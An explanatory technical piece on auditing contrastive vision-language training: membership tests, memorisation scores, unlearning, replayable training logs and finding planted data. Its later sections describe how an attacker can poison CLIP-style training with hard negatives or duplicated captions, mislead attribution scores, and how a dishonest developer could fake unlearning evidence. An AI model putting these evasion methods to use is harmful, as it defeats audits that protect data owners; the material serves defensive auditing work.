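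A ranking test could in principle cover such passages. The owner would publish one of 1,000 versions of a passage, then rank all the versions by their similarity to queries that the passage resembles but does not answer. If training pushed the published version away from those queries, it should rank unusually low, and it would come last by chance at most once in 1,000 times. This proposal follows from the ranking argument, which guarantees that false accusations are rare but not that the test would detect the training.

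### How much did the model remember?

Memorisation studies compare a model that trained on a record with one that did not. CLIP has no decoder to turn embeddings back into an image or text, so the evidence has to come from the embeddings themselves. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes work by Jayaraman and colleagues on "déjà vu" memorisation, in which a CLIP model retains objects from a training image that the caption never mentioned. They find the public images nearest to the record in the embedding space and count how many of the training image's objects appear in them. They then repeat this with a reference model that was not trained on the pair. A larger gap between the two models' results indicates more memorisation. Randomising the caption text during training reduced memorisation the most without much harm to performance.

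Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, point out that this test needs an accurate object detector and public images similar to the training data. Their own measure, CLIPMem, uses only similarities. It defines a pair's alignment as

alignment = similarity of the photograph and its caption − average similarity of the photograph to unseen captions − average similarity of the caption to unseen photographs

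A pair's memorisation score is its alignment in a model trained with it minus its alignment in a model trained without it. Training two models for every pair would take too much compute, so the researchers left thousands of pairs out of the second model's training data at once and put a different group in their place.

They gave 500 of the pairs wrong captions, and these scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs. The text network memorised more than the image network, which complicates using the score to look for poison. A planted pair could score high because its caption's embedding moved, but Carlini and Terzis's attack succeeds only if the photograph's embedding moves.

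The unseen captions and photographs in the formula took no part in training, so a pair's score does not include its effect as a negative on other training pairs. The experiment offers some indirect evidence that swapping ordinary negatives had little effect on average. Pairs that both models trained on had about the same average score as pairs that neither had seen, although the two models had compared the shared pairs with partly different negatives. A hard negative that an attacker chose for one photograph could still have a large effect that the average would hide.

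### Can anyone remove its effect?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. Subtracting a record's own past gradients would not achieve this even under an ordinary loss, because those gradients influenced every later step. Under a coupled loss, the subtraction would also leave in place the record's effect on other records' gradients within the same step. With CLIP's batch size and 32 passes through the data, each caption serves as a wrong answer 32,767 × 32 times, or about a million. If training uses a memory queue, the caption's embedding also affects images in later batches.

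Retraining from scratch without the record removes all of its influence. For ordinary losses, an exact method that takes less compute is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and retrain only the model whose data included the record. This would also work for a contrastive loss if the trainer never compared records from different parts, but each record's negatives would then come from a smaller pool.

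Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed an approximate unlearning method for contrastive models in *Alignment Calibration*. It continues training with the usual loss on the records to be kept and adds three terms for the deleted ones. The first makes the model's representations of altered copies of the same deleted image less alike, which reverses the pull between positive pairs. The second keeps the usual push away from negatives to preserve the model's general performance. The third makes the representations of different deleted images more alike, so that their owners can see a change.

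In the paper's formula, the negatives for the retained records still come from the whole original dataset, including the deleted records. Alignment Calibration therefore reverses a deleted record's role as a positive but still uses it as a negative. Someone who wanted a developer to stop using a photograph altogether might not accept this as deletion.

The method came close to retraining on the measures the researchers chose. After they used it to delete 10% of CIFAR-10 from a MoCo model, the model's results differed from a retrained model's by an average of 0.92 percentage points across five measures of accuracy and membership inference. The best alternative differed by 1.39 points. Unlearning took about 2 minutes, and retraining took 109. When the researchers deleted half of the data from a SimCLR model, the average difference was 4.16 points.

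They also tested deleting 10% of a CLIP model's training pairs. The average similarity of the deleted pairs, multiplied by 100, was 62.1 before deletion, 49.8 after retraining without them and 51.2 after Alignment Calibration. Maximising the loss on the deleted pairs, a common method for ordinary models, hardly changed the figure. None of these tests measured whether the deleted records still affected the model through their use as negatives. One way to check would be to measure the similarity between retained photographs and captions that resemble the deleted ones, and compare the results for the unlearned and retrained models.

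#### What the owner of the data can see

An owner who asks for deletion usually cannot retrain the model for comparison, so the obvious check is a forgetting score, which measures how much less similar the model's representations of two altered copies of an image are after unlearning. Wang and colleagues achieved perfect unlearning by retraining a MoCo model without 4,500 images, yet the scores averaged only 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.081. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an owner of eight images would see an average below zero about 19% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the images had not been unlearned. The owner would need about 42 images for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero.

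Alignment Calibration's third term makes the change easier to see. The owner compares every pair of images before and after unlearning, and can see the pattern with as few as eight images. But the developer creates this pattern deliberately, and a model retrained from scratch would not be expected to show it. The pattern is therefore evidence that the developer ran the procedure, not that the records' influence has gone, and a dishonest developer could train a model to show it without removing that influence.

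### Is the developer's account true?

A proof of training data lets a developer show an auditor which data produced a model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the later copy. Small differences are normal because hardware doesn't always round numbers the same way.

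Replaying all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so the paper adds a check that takes less. Language models fit data best just after training on it, and this advantage fades. If the developer lists the true data for a segment, the loss on those data should be unusually low in the next saved copy of the model. Checking 1% of the data this way, together with the check on data order, added about 1.3% to the training compute. On GPT-2, the check could detect that a developer had skipped even a small part of the listed data.

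This check needs changes for a contrastive loss, because a pair has no loss without negatives. In the earlier example, the dog pair's loss is 0.128 with the puppy caption in the batch and 0.0009 without it. An auditor would have to use the same negatives for every saved copy and choose negatives hard enough for the loss to show a difference.

Replay needs no such change because it recomputes the whole batch. It can also expose undisclosed extra data, which the loss check misses because the auditor doesn't know what to test. However, the auditor replays only some segments, and by the paper's own account, its methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The methods therefore cannot yet detect planted backdoors, and they do not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

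*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays training that a customer has outsourced and compares gradients instead of model weights. It first measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different hardware, then rejects anything beyond that range. Honest training failed the check at most 1.1% of the time. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule and stayed within the allowed range. This attacker defeated each of three earlier methods in at least one setting. OVIG increased computation by 14.3%. The tests covered language, vision and image-generation models, but not swapped negatives in a contrastive batch.

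*PoLO* (2025) avoids replay by embedding a chain of watermarks in the model, each derived from the one before. This leaves no replay to forge, but the watermarks do not show which records trained the model or which ones shared a batch. Like the sampling checks described earlier, replay cannot detect poisoned records that the developer listed in good faith.

### What a log must hold

Replaying training with a coupled loss requires more information than a standard training log holds. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a standard log for replay holds the model's weights at each saved point, the index numbers of the records used, and extra information such as the optimiser's state (the running averages that many training methods keep).

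| What to log | Which training needs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which records the loss compared, including any smaller groups | Contrastive, pairwise sigmoid and top-k losses | The comparison set determines each example's gradient |
| Order of the batches | Memory queues, and any replay | Earlier batches supply the negatives |
| Random seeds | Any training with random crops or noise | The same image gives a different embedding after a different crop |
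| Queue contents and the slow second network | MoCo | The stored embeddings come from older versions of the network |
| Mined negatives | Dense retrieval | Searching again with a different index may find other passages |
| Completions, their rewards and their groups | GRPO | Every reward affects the whole group's advantages |

For GRPO, the log must include the text of the completions as well as the rewards. If the auditor regenerated the completions, a small rounding difference could change one word and everything after it.

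An auditor who replays one segment has to accept the queue stored at its start, which a dishonest trainer could have altered. The auditor should therefore check that the queue at the end of each segment matches the one at the start of the next, within rounding error. A queue of 65,536 embeddings, each with 128 four-byte numbers, takes up only 34 megabytes.

Logging batch membership takes more space but is still practical. A run with CLIP's 400 million pairs, batches of 32,768, and the 32 passes that Wang and colleagues give as the standard setting in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, has 390,625 updates and 12.8 billion batch places. Storing a four-byte record number for each place takes 51 gigabytes. The log could instead store which of about 12,207 batches each record joined in each pass, which needs 14 bits per entry, or 22 gigabytes. Adding a 32-byte fingerprint of every record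 to detect later changes takes another 12.8 gigabytes. A verified seed and the sampling code could replace the membership log.

The log itself can be sensitive. Li and colleagues' privacy guarantee for DP-GCL, for example, assumes that outsiders cannot see the private data or the intermediate states of training, so it does not cover leaks of those states. A developer would have to restrict such a log to trusted auditors.

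### Finding planted data

Attribution methods have found mislabelled pairs in contrastive training data, as in the ECIF tests. Deliberate poison is harder to find, and two leading attribution methods often missed it even under ordinary losses. CLIPMem scores are higher on average for wrongly captioned pairs, which suggests another way to search, but the averages do not show how many clean pairs would score as highly as the poison. The auditor would also have to train a second model without the suspected data.

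Attackers can also make attribution misleading. Planting many copies of a caption keeps each copy's leave-one-out score low, as in the earlier example with a hundred duplicates. With a coupled loss, an attacker can also raise the score of someone else's record. Adding the puppy caption to the dog pair's batch increases the pull on the dog pair about 130-fold. A method such as TracIn, which can score each pair by the gradient of its own row, may then give the clean dog pair a much higher score. An auditor who deleted the highest-scoring pairs could remove the dog pair and keep the puppy pair that caused the change. This follows from the formulas for a single update, which do not give the size of the effect over a whole run.

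#### One poisoned batch

Suppose a batch contains the clean dog pair and two pairs planted by an attacker. The first planted pair is a photograph of another dog with a caption about basketball. The second is the puppy photograph with its correct caption, and the attacker put this pair in the batch to act as a hard negative for the clean dog pair. The table shows what each tool could be expected to find, based on how it works.

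| Tool | Dog with a basketball caption | Correctly captioned puppy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether captions fit their photographs | Probably flags it | Misses it |
| Membership test | May show that the model trained on it | May show that the model trained on it, but not its effect on the dog pair |
| CLIPMem | Probably gives it a high score | Probably gives it an ordinary score |
| Attribution by the pair's own row | Can detect the false match | Misses its effect on the dog pair |
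| Attribution that covers both roles | Can detect the false match | Can detect its effect on the dog pair, but may underestimate it |
| Alignment Calibration | Weakens the false match | Keeps using it as a negative |
| Replay from a batch log | Confirms that the trainer used it | Confirms that it shared a batch with the dog pair |

Replay would also let the auditor measure the puppy pair's effect directly. The auditor can restore the batch and the model's parameters, leave out the puppy pair, recompute the gradients, and see how far the pull on the dog pair falls. The log can also help identify the attacker. Someone who only posts pictures on the web cannot choose which batch the pictures join, so if the dog and puppy pairs share a batch in pass after pass, the auditor should investigate the sampler and the storage system before looking for whoever posted the puppy.
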